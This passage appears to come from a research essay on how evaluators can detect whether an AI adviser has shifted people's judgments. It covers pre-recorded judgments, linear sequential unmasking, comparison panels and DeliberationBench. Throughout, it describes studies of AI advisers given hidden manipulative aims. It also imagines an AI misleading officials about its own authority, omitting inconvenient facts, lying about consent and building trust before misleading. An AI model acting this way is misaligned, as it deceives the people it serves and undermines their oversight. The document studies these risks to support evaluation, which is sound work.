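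However, people also trusted good advice less when a warden was present, and helpful advisers succeeded 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes treated an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it encouraged some people's fear of the worst case and presented the adviser's interest in higher expected returns as suspicious. Some changes were harmless. For example, people who refused a coding assistant access to a whole folder often offered to upload the particular files it needed.

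The warden improves results by 35.0 points when the adviser is manipulative and worsens them by 8.6 when the adviser is helpful. By the same break-even reasoning, it does more good than harm if more than about 20% of advisers are manipulative (8.6 ÷ 43.6). In the experiment, half of them were. If only 2% were, the warden would do more harm than good, unless a manipulated decision was much worse than a missed recommendation.

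Wachowiak and colleagues had no group who decided alone, so their results can't show whether people with both a manipulative adviser and a warden chose better than they would have with neither. Some of the 30.4% may have preferred the weaker candidate or the expensive fund anyway. The warden is also an AI with access to the judge. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and a warden with its own aims could use that trust to turn them against honest advice.

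### Estimating the risk, and questions without an answer key

The break-even rule needs a value for *q*, the chance that the help misleads. The researchers chose *q* in the experiments, but when a judge is trying to find out whether an AI's values are good, *q* depends on those values. Someone who could show that an AI misleads people less than 10% of the time would already know a good deal about its values.

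Testing the AI on questions with known answers gives only a rough estimate of *q*. Suppose an adviser gives the health service 1,000 recommendations and misleads it in one, about whether officials should let the adviser close hospitals without their approval. Its overall rate is 0.1%, far below any of the thresholds above, but its rate for that decision is 100%. The relevant *q* is the one for the decision at hand. An AI has most reason to mislead people about its own authority, and officials have few past cases of that kind to check.

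All the other quantities in the rule need an answer key, which subjective questions lack. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applies debate to such questions, so it measures which side won rather than how accurate the judges were. The AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their own prior beliefs. On factual questions, an experimenter can notice when this advantage misleads judges. On a question of values, a judge would hear a stronger case for whatever view the debaters had acquired in training, and no score would reveal it. The experiment used an AI judge, so it is unknown how strongly this advantage would affect people.

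The rule can still help with the factual parts of a value judgment. If the AI claims that closing the small hospital would save 12 lives a year, officials could check how often people judged similar past forecasts correctly with and without the AI's arguments. But for the claim that saving 12 lives a year justifies longer journeys for 9,000 people, *p0*, *p1* and *p2* are undefined until someone decides which verdict is correct.

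Like Sabour and colleagues, Wachowiak and colleagues had a known correct answer because they had planted a bad aim in the adviser. But the planted aims went against goals that participants already had, such as earning a good return, so participants did not have to judge which goals were worth having.

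## Evidence on recording a judgment before exposure

If the manipulative advisers in the warden experiment had talked people out of their goals, instead of just steering them to a bad choice, people might not have noticed. If they had written down their goals or opinions before exposure, they could have checked whether these had changed.

### A rule or a yardstick

Like the house buyer's price in Section 1, a judgment recorded before exposure can serve either as a binding rule or as a baseline for measuring how far the person's view has moved.

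*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which looks at how people rely on AI advice, names four outcomes that can follow when a person records an answer and then receives advice that contradicts it:

| First answer | AI's advice | She keeps her answer | She switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Error avoided | Error caused |
| Wrong | Right | Error kept | Error corrected |

A binding rule makes the judge keep the answer she recorded before seeing the AI's advice. This prevents every error the AI could cause but also keeps every error it could correct, so it carries the same risk of lock-in as the sealed envelope in Section 3. If her recorded answer is only a yardstick, she is free to switch, and comparing her two answers shows whether she did. When her first answer matches the advice, the comparison can't show whether she relied on the AI or simply held the same view.

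For judgments of degree, researchers use a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

Suppose an official rates the hospital closure 3 out of 10, the AI argues that it deserves 9, and she ends at 6. She has moved 3 of the 6 points towards the AI's rating, so the weight is 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. They add that moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate. A judge assessing an AI's values can't assume that its advice is well meant, so she can't use halfway as a benchmark.

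### Why memory is a poor yardstick

The written record would be unnecessary if people could accurately report whether an AI had changed their minds. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested how well people can report changes in their own beliefs. They asked students early in a term whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and picked 128 who held firm views on either side. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a text of about 1,900 words that argued for one side, gave a new rating, and then tried to recall the old one. The table puts all the students on one nine-point scale, where 1 is the most extreme version of the view each student started with.

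| Text the student read | Original rating | Rating after reading | Original rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the student's view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Opposed the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |

Students who read an opposing text changed their ratings by 1.79 points but remembered a change of only 0.44. Part of the gap may be the usual drift of extreme ratings (Section 1), because Wolfe and Williams chose students who had given strong answers. Even those who read a supporting text drifted by 0.42. If we subtract that drift, about two-thirds of the change the opposing text caused also appeared in the students' memories of their earlier views. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same figures.

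Wolfe and Williams suggest that people reconstruct an old opinion from their current one, assuming they haven't changed much. Students who remembered the text better did not recall their earlier views more accurately, so paying close attention to an argument doesn't seem to help people remember what they thought before.

AI can change opinions without presenting an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and had secret instructions to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those with the assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

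In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of people whose view the assistant shared recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of people whose view it opposed. The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. They asked at the end what each person had thought beforehand. The assistant had shifted these recalled opinions too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so measuring change against them would have hidden part of its influence.

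### Experts who judge before they see the AI's advice

Writing down a judgment might also protect it directly, by making people form their own view before an AI gives them one. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's opinion alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their diagnosis.

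*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, doctors first wrote their own answers using ordinary resources such as Google, and the AI then compared their reasoning with its own and criticised both.

| Measure | Recorded a judgment first | Saw the AI's opinion from the start |
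|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy, all findings | 90% | 91% |
| Radiologists' accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 94% | 96% |
| Radiologists' accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 66% | 62% |
| Doctors' average score | 82% | 85% |

Neither overall difference was statistically significant. The two middle rows suggest why order makes little difference to the total. Recording a judgment first loses 2 points when the AI is right and gains 4 when it is wrong. By the break-even rule in Section 4, it improves the total only if the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases (2 ÷ 6), and this AI was wrong in about 6%. The exact threshold is unreliable because these are small differences between small groups. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if a prior judgment makes people less responsive to advice of any quality.

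The radiologists who recorded first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those where the two disagreed. Each finding was either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in every disagreement. Since the AI was 94% accurate and these radiologists 90%, the AI must have been right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. By keeping their own judgments, the radiologists kept about two errors for every one they avoided. Some of these errors may be fair differences of opinion, because the correct answers came from a majority vote of other radiologists and Fogliato and colleagues deliberately chose X-rays on which experts disagreed.

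The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues changed their minds much more readily. Their first answers scored 75%, and their answers after the AI's critique scored 82%. On the part of the test that covered the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The gains totaled 102 points and the losses 13. Holding the doctors to their first answers would have prevented both, so it would have made sense only if a lost point did about eight times as much harm as a gained point did good.

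One likely reason for the difference is that the radiologists saw only a marker and a confidence score for each finding, whereas the doctors read a reasoned critique. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues (Section 4), judges also recorded an answer first, but they kept a correct answer only about half the time when a misleading consultant argued against it. People therefore seem much more likely to keep a prior judgment when they see only a label than when they read an argument. This reading is tentative, since the studies differ in many other ways, but it matters because an AI that wanted approval would present arguments.

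### What the judge has seen before she writes

The strength of a prior judgment also depends on what it is based on. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products three times each on a five-point scale. Participants first rated each product after reading its description. They rated it again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and after reading some of the reviews, and the order of the summary and the reviews varied between participants. The researchers rewrote real summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each.

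Everyone recorded a rating based on a description alone before seeing an AI summary and customer reviews. The summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points when people saw it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Recording the earlier rating did little to protect people from the summary's influence, and reading the reviews first did more. People also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had moved their ratings further.

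This suggests that officials judging the hospital closure should read the ambulance logs and the villagers' letters before recording an opinion. An opinion based only on a one-page briefing would probably change as easily as the ratings based on product descriptions.

Wrong AI advice can sway even experts who have full access to the evidence. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7%. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight in their final answers as their own first estimate, and its weight increased under time pressure. The researchers used the first estimates to measure the AI's influence, and the two-week gap made it less likely that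 the experts felt bound by them.

Trust in the source also matters. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The imagined adviser in Section 4, which misled officials only about its own authority, could build trust in the same way.

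People can also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

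Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' diagnoses influenced the AI, even though it had been told to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written. In a sample of 58 cases, its suggestions included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Its suggestions were therefore partly a repetition of the doctors' own opinions. An AI that aimed to persuade could use the same information to find the weakest point in a judge's reasoning, so it is safer not to show it the judge's prior judgment.

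### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have turned the idea of judging first into a working procedure. A fingerprint examiner compares a trace from a crime scene, which may be smudged or partial, with a clean reference print from a suspect. If she looks at the suspect's print first, she may start to see its features in the smudge. Linear sequential unmasking prevents this by controlling the order in which she sees things:

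1. She examines the trace on its own, without the suspect's print or any account of the case.
2. She records the features she can see and how sure she is of each.
3. Only then does she see the reference print and compare the two.
4. If the comparison leads her to revise what she recorded about the trace, she logs the change and the reason for it and leaves the original entry in place.

The examiner may revise her first description, but anyone who reviews the case can compare the revision with the original and see which features she found before she knew what to look for. Unlike the blinded assessors in some clinical trials, she eventually sees all the relevant information.

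*Biased and Biasing* links the procedure to the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly tied to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning contributed to the error, and the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response.

A later version extends the idea to every kind of forensic evidence. It orders the evidence by three criteria, which *Evaluating the validity of testimony* lists as biasing power, objectivity and relevance. Experts start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist, for example, examines the body before hearing the police's theory of the death.

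An evaluator of an AI could follow the same order. For example, if an AI that manages a hospital's appointments had moved several hundred patients to a private clinic, the evaluator would first read the log of its actions, write down what she thinks it was trying to achieve, and only then read its explanation. If the explanation changed her mind, she could check her notes to see which of her observations had changed.

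The support for linear sequential unmasking is mostly indirect. It rests on an account of how bias works and on errors like the Mayfield case. A measured fall in laboratories' error rates would be stronger evidence. In experiments on AI advice, which vary the order in much the same way, the order changed how far people followed the advice but did little for overall accuracy. The log of changes is easier to defend because reviewers can use it regardless of how accurate the expert is.

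A log is most useful if it includes reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examines trainee radiologists who reread mammograms with an AI's help and explained each change. When they changed the classification, some said the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first reading. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A reviewer can look at the image again to check whether a trainee had overlooked something, but a change based on trust is deference to the AI. People often don't know what moved them, as the writers with the opinionated assistant showed, so a reviewer should treat their stated reasons as leads to follow up.

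### When writing an opinion down changes it

The radiologists who recorded first may have been cautious because writing down an opinion makes it harder to change. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse decisions, partly because they have already put effort into them and look for evidence that they were right. Reopening a finished diagnosis is also extra work. When these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion.

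Answering a question can also shift a person's opinion, depending on its wording. *Pretesting as determinant of attitude change in evaluation research* (1979) describes an experiment on a self-teaching textbook with 119 undergraduates. An initial questionnaire made up mostly of negative statements about this kind of teaching distorted the results of a later one. A form that asked officials "How worried are you about AI in hospitals?" might similarly distort their later answers.

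The Solomon four-group design tests for both effects. Researchers assign people at random to four groups, so that they can compare those who gave an opinion beforehand with those who didn't, both with and without exposure. As DocMcKee's *Solomon four-group design* explains, the comparison shows the effect of the treatment, the effect of the early question, and whether one alters the other. Here are invented results for average support for the hospital closure, out of 100:

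| Group | Writes an opinion first | Hears the AI | Support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 52 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 40 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 60 |
| 4 | No | No | 40 |

Groups 2 and 4 were not exposed to the AI, and only group 2 wrote down an opinion first. Both ended at 40, so writing an opinion down did not change it by itself. The AI raised support by 12 points among people who had written first (52 − 40) and by 20 points among those who had not (60 − 40), so writing first reduced the AI's effect by 8 points. If group 2 had ended at 35, writing alone would have lowered support by 5 points, and we would need group 4 to detect this.

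With the same number of people in each group, this design needs four times as many participants to measure the 8-point difference as precisely as the AI's average effect, so many studies use only the first two groups or the last two. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for opinions both before and after their AI conversations, so their results can't show whether asking first made people harder to persuade. Jakesch and colleagues chose not to ask first, and had to rely on memory for the baseline.

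Even a full four-group experiment can't show whether people who recorded their judgment before exposure resisted a bad argument or ignored a good one, unless the question has a known answer.

### An early answer that rests on a mistake

People can often check the facts behind a value question even when the question has no known answer. Suppose an official writes, before hearing from the AI, that she opposes closing a small hospital and rates the plan 2 out of 10. Her reason is that people in the countryside should not die sooner to save the health service money. She believes that the hospital treats heart attacks on site, so closing it would make patients wait 15 minutes longer for treatment.

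In fact, the small hospital can't unblock an artery. It stabilises patients and sends them on to the larger hospital, which takes another 70 minutes. Driving straight to the larger hospital would add 15 minutes to the journey but avoid that delay, so patients would get treatment 55 minutes sooner. Her written answer therefore opposes a plan that her own values favour. If she had made it binding, she would have kept the hospital open and, on the AI's forecast, allowed about 12 avoidable deaths a year.

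Her earlier answer works better as a yardstick but is still ambiguous. Once the AI tells her about the transfers, she raises her rating from 2 to 7. The same change could also occur if the AI persuaded her that rural deaths matter less than she had thought.

A judge can make her record more informative by separating her values from her factual predictions. One entry might read "I oppose any change that makes people in the countryside more likely to die of a heart attack", and another "I expect the closure to delay their treatment by 15 minutes". If only the second entry changes after she talks to the AI, a colleague can check the transfer times in the ambulance logs without talking to the AI. If the first entry changes, the logs can't explain it, and the colleague has good reason to read the conversation.

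This works only for considerations she wrote down. She may have had another reason to oppose the closure, that old people want to be near their families when they are ill, and left it out because it seemed obvious. The AI may also propose something nobody had considered, such as keeping the building open as a daytime clinic with an ambulance on site. She has no prior judgment on that option, so somebody would have to interpret her old entries, as with the officials' instruction in Section 3.

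The AI can also choose which of her mistakes to correct. Suppose she also assumed that the larger hospital has spare beds, when it is full every winter. An AI that favoured the closure could tell her about the transfers without mentioning the beds. Everything it told her would be true, and the log would contain a single, well-supported change. The colleague would find the omission only by checking the entries that had not changed.

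## Experiments that compare exposed people with unexposed panels

A judge who writes down her view before talking to an AI can later see whether her view changed, but not whether it would have changed anyway. She may have read the news in the meantime or thought about the question again. To account for this, researchers ask similar people who did not talk to the AI the same questions at the same times.

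### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Suppose a health authority picks two panels at random and asks both whether they support closing a small hospital. One panel then talks with an AI that favours the closure. A month later the authority asks both panels again.

| Panel | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the AI | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
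| Did not talk with it | 40% | 45% | +5 points |

Something other than the AI moved the unexposed panel by 5 points, perhaps a newspaper story about ambulance delays. The authority subtracts that change and credits the AI with the rest:

effect = (70 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 25 points

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that the exposed panel would also have moved by 5 points without exposure to the AI. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable. It would be a poor assumption if the authority had compared people who chose to consult the AI with people who didn't, because the first group may already have been becoming more favorable to the plan.

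The 25 points don't show how the AI changed people's minds. It may have told them, as in Section 5, that closing the small hospital would get heart attack patients treated sooner, which gave people who cared about deaths in the countryside a good reason to switch. Or it may have told them, falsely, that the villagers had already agreed to the closure. Either explanation would produce the same table, and so would a mixture in which the fact accounted for 15 points and the lie for 10. Larger panels would make the estimate of 25 more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is true.

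The authority could narrow the possibilities with a third panel that reads the facts the AI relied on, after independent doctors have checked them. If support in that panel rose from 40% to 60%, accurate information could account for 15 of the 25 points. The other 10 might still have a harmless explanation, since an AI, unlike a leaflet, can answer questions. But the authority would know it needed to read the conversations.

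### How large the panels must be

If each panel answers once, after the exposure, the number of people it needs is roughly

people per panel = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ gap²

Here *p* is the level of support. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With support near 50% and a gap of 5 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,568 people per panel. Detecting a 25-point gap takes only about 63 people per panel, but detecting a 2-point gap takes 9,800. An AI that shifted opinion by 2 points a year could therefore move it a long way over a decade before a comparison using panels of ordinary size detected the change.

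Asking everyone both before and after can reduce these numbers, because subtracting the first answers removes differences between people that existed all along. The reduction depends on how stable people's answers are. If *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers, the subtraction multiplies the formula's result by 2 × (1 − *r*). Detecting the 5-point gap takes about 630 people per panel when *r* is 0.8, but there is no reduction when *r* is 0.5.

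Opinions about new technology may be closer to the second case. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two public consultations that Meta held in 2022 and 2023 about virtual worlds and AI chatbots. Some of the people Meta recruited answered both surveys but took no part in the discussions. For every pair of these people, Goyal and colleagues checked whether the one who supported a proposal more strongly in the first survey still did so in the second. On a typical question, about 65% of pairs in the 2022 group and 69% in the 2023 group kept their order, where random answers would give 50%. If the answers follow a bell curve, those figures correspond to *r* values of roughly 0.45 and 0.57.

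The same measure can detect influence that doesn't show up in averages. If an AI changed the mind of everyone on an evenly divided panel, as in Section 3, the average would stay the same, but every pair who had disagreed would swap places. On 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, fewer pairs kept their order among people who took part in Meta's discussions than in the survey-only group. Discussion changed how people's opinions ranked against each other even on questions where average support hardly moved.

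### What the unexposed people do instead

What the comparison measures depends on what the unexposed panel does instead of talking to the AI. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them then discussed it with a model instructed to win them over using manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. The unexposed third read six persuasive cards, all of which leaned towards one side.

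Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios against the cards, so a ratio of 1 means that the AI changed minds as often as the cards did, not that it had no effect. Suppose 20% of people would switch sides without seeing anything, and 40% switch after either reading the cards or talking to the AI. The AI's odds ratio is then 1 against the cards, but about 2.7 (0.67 ÷ 0.25) against people who saw nothing.

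On supplements, the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this could be partly because the health cards, which took the form of reviews from a focus group, were more effective than the cards on policy and investment. Their comparison is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a one-sided leaflet, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot influences people in total.

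Sabour and colleagues instead compared manipulative agents with a neutral AI, which isolates the effect of the hidden aim. But people also changed their minds while talking to the neutral agent, perhaps because of it. In the emotional scenarios, 28.2% of decisions switched to the best option with the neutral agent and 11.7% with the manipulative one. The study had no group that decided alone, so we can't tell how much of the 28.2% was due to the neutral agent.

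| Researchers | What the comparison group did | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote a post without an assistant | The effect of a biased assistant's suggestions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Had a chat about a neutral subject | The effect of a persuasive conversation about the issue |
| Sabour and colleagues | Talked with a neutral AI | The effect of an AI's hidden aim |
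| Akbulut and colleagues | Read one-sided cards | How far a conversation with an AI outdoes one-sided text |
| Goyal and colleagues | Answered two surveys | The effect of a whole event, including briefings, experts and discussion |

These comparisons can't separate learning from manipulation on their own, so Akbulut and colleagues also examined how the AI argued. They used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of replies from the model without them. Yet on public policy the two models changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally often. Conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to change minds.

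Crude tactics may not work well, and both models may have succeeded by giving people information. But that information could have been one-sided, because both models had a hidden goal and instructions to argue for one side. The eight tactics don't include leaving out facts on the other side, so the AI in Section 5 that told an official about hospital transfers but not about the shortage of winter beds would have passed this test.

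### DeliberationBench and the deliberative poll

An unexposed panel has the same limitation as the baselines in Section 3, which treat good and bad influence alike. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing people who have talked to an AI with people who have been through a kind of exposure that most of us would trust. They chose the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s:

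1. Researchers ask a random, representative sample of citizens to rate a set of proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
2. The participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree, and question experts who hold competing views.
3. The researchers ask for the ratings again.

The change between the two sets of ratings estimates how the public's views would move if people had the time and information to think properly. If an AI moves people the same way, that is some reason to think its influence is benign, while a shift in the opposite direction is a reason to investigate.

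Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate policy, voting rules and the behaviour of AI chatbots. They recruited 4,088 other Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and rated the proposals again.

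Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The researchers encouraged them to treat the model as a discussion partner, and told the model only to hide its name and maker. This makes the experiment closer to ordinary use than those in which an AI tries to persuade.

The other quarter talked to the same models about travel. Half of the topics concerned chatbots, and a pleasant chat on any subject might change someone's view of whether chatbots should seem human. The travel group shows how much opinions shift from chatting with an AI and answering the same questions twice. According to its supplement, *DeliberationBench* also instructed the travel models to avoid other subjects. Otherwise, people who had just answered questions about tax might have brought up the subject, and the comparison group would no longer have been unexposed.

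Among those who discussed the topic, ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. These figures count movement in either direction, so they include some random variation. For the main comparison, Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average change on each proposal, in the polls and after the AI conversations, and checked whether the two were correlated.

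| Group | Association with the polls, political proposals | Association with the polls, chatbot proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the topic with an AI | Positive (*p* = 0.02) | Positive (*p* = 0.01) |
| Discussed travel with an AI | Not significant (*p* = 0.46) | Not significant (*p* = 0.26) |

Proposals that gained support in the polls therefore tended to gain support after people talked to an AI about them. The *p*-values show that this is unlikely to be chance, but they don't measure how close the match is. Hewitt and colleagues point out that random error in both sets of ratings makes the match look weaker than it is.

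The lack of a significant association in the travel group is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 85 people per topic talked about travel, compared with about 255 who discussed the topic, so the travel group's averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the association was stronger in the discussion group would be more convincing than finding it significant in one group and not in the other.

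The researchers also found no significant overall differences between the six models, and call the results strikingly similar. This is partly to be expected, because each model discussed each topic with about 43 people, and a simple comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants did notice differences in the conversations, rating GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities and DeepSeek V3.1 higher, though the two had similar effects on their opinions. As in the experiments in Section 1, people's impressions of an AI were a poor guide to how much it had influenced them.

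### Polarisation rose with the AI and fell in the polls

People's ratings moved closer together in the polls and further apart after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues measured this by the standard deviation of the ratings on each proposal, which had fallen by 0.13 points in the polls. After the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the AI conversations (a rise of 0.03, which could easily be chance).

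They suggest that the models may have been sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, though their analysis does not confirm this. A simpler possible explanation is that people in a deliberative poll meet others who disagree with them and may soften their views as a result, while people who talk alone with a chatbot, even a balanced one, don't have those meetings.

Neither half of the contrast is secure. The rise after the AI conversations was significant compared with the same people's earlier answers, but not compared with the travel group (*p* = 0.07). The fall in the polls may also owe less to discussion than it seems. In Meta's consultations, opinions drew closer together even among people who only answered surveys:

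| Consultation | Typical change in variance, discussion group | Typical change in variance, survey-only group |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −4.0% | −6.8% |
| 2023 | −9.3% | −5.8% |

In 2022, the people who took no part in the discussions converged more than those who did. If ratings start with a standard deviation of 3 points, a 6% fall in variance reduces the standard deviation by about 0.09, most of the 0.13 fall in the polls. The comparison is rough, because the 2022 consultation covered different questions and the 2023 one, which supplied the benchmark's chatbot proposals, included three countries whose ratings the benchmark doesn't use. Still, anyone who uses a deliberative poll as a standard should first subtract the changes in the poll's own unexposed panel.

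### Whether a trusted exposure is a better standard than none

In the hospital example, suppose the health authority also runs a deliberative poll, and support for the closure rises from 40% to 65%. The AI moved people by 25 points compared with the unexposed panel, but by only 5 compared with the people who deliberated. If support in the poll had instead fallen to 30%, the AI would have moved people in the opposite direction from informed discussion, which is a good reason to investigate. The comparison with the unexposed panel can't distinguish these cases, because the difference is 25 points in both.

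Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who created the benchmark, give a second argument for it in their blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* They warn that rewarding models for leaving opinions unchanged might lead the models to stop users from changing their minds even when the users want to, which is the lock-in problem from Section 3.

But the benchmark compares only the views people end up with. The same post acknowledges that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting one side of the story. An AI that won support for the closure by lying about the villagers would score well if poll participants happened to favour the closure for better reasons. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether models increase people's belief in true information and represent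 different viewpoints fairly.

They also ask readers to assume that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences, such as new information and reflection. Goyal and colleagues found some evidence on this in a third event they studied, where 617 people from American colleges discussed political and economic reforms in 116 small groups. The researchers used GPT-4 models to score whether each spoken statement supported the proposal and how well the speaker justified it. Groups that voiced more support moved further towards the proposal. An increase of 1 on the 0-to-2 support scale was associated with a rise of 1.6 points in the group's average rating, and a rise of 1.2 points among members who had said nothing on the subject.

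The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, which Goyal and colleagues take as a sign that people respond to well-reasoned arguments. But the justification score measured whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes". A vivid anecdote would score well, and it could mislead people as easily as inform them. The silent members may have been weighing the arguments or just going along with the group. Goyal and colleagues say their data can't establish what caused the shifts, since people may have changed their minds after reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly.

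The benchmark also inherits the poll's peculiarities. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that nobody can choose from a neutral position. They add that the ideal behind deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and all their participants were American. Polls also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. The benchmark relies on one sample for each proposal, so using it assumes that opinions in other samples would have shifted in much the same way.

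An AI might even be a better influence than the poll. If it told people a relevant fact that the briefing had left out, they might rightly move the other way. Hewitt and colleagues agree that penalising the model for this would be wrong, and they recommend examining each large divergence individually, especially where the AI's influence would benefit the company that made it.

That recommendation matters more than the overall association. A model could follow the polls on 64 of the 65 proposals and push people the wrong way on the one that affects its maker's profits, and the association would hardly change. This is most likely on the chatbot topics, which include whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them and whether they should draw out users' deepest feelings. Here people were discussing rules for AI with an AI, which is closer to the case that worries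 alignment researchers than a conversation about tax. However, the models were not instructed to argue for their own interests, and the experiment offers little evidence of what would happen if one did.

For these reasons, the benchmark is more useful for flagging problems with an AI's influence than for certifying that influence as good. Kroner Dale and colleagues take a similar view. They say that developers should not train models to score highly on it and that a perfect match isn't the goal. They consider a zero or negative association the worrying result.

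To apply it more widely, they hope to use simulated users instead of people, since they can't run thousands of conversations for every new model. They would run a human experiment only when the simulation shows something unusual. But if the simulation fails to predict how a new model persuades real people, they won't run the human experiment that would catch the error. Christiano's counterfactual oversight (Section 2) avoids this problem by choosing cases for human review at random. A few randomly chosen human experiments would offer the same protection here.

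### When a developer asks the public about AI

When AI developers consult the public about how their systems should behave, it also matters what the participants had been exposed to. Half of the topics in DeliberationBench come from a community forum that Meta held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, described the forum's subject as the principles that generative AI chatbots could reflect. Meta said it was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them.

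*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who deliberated over a weekend with an unexposed panel of 1,108 who only answered the two surveys. Chang and colleagues applied the difference-in-differences calculation to about 36 proposals in each country and found 11 significant effects in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States.

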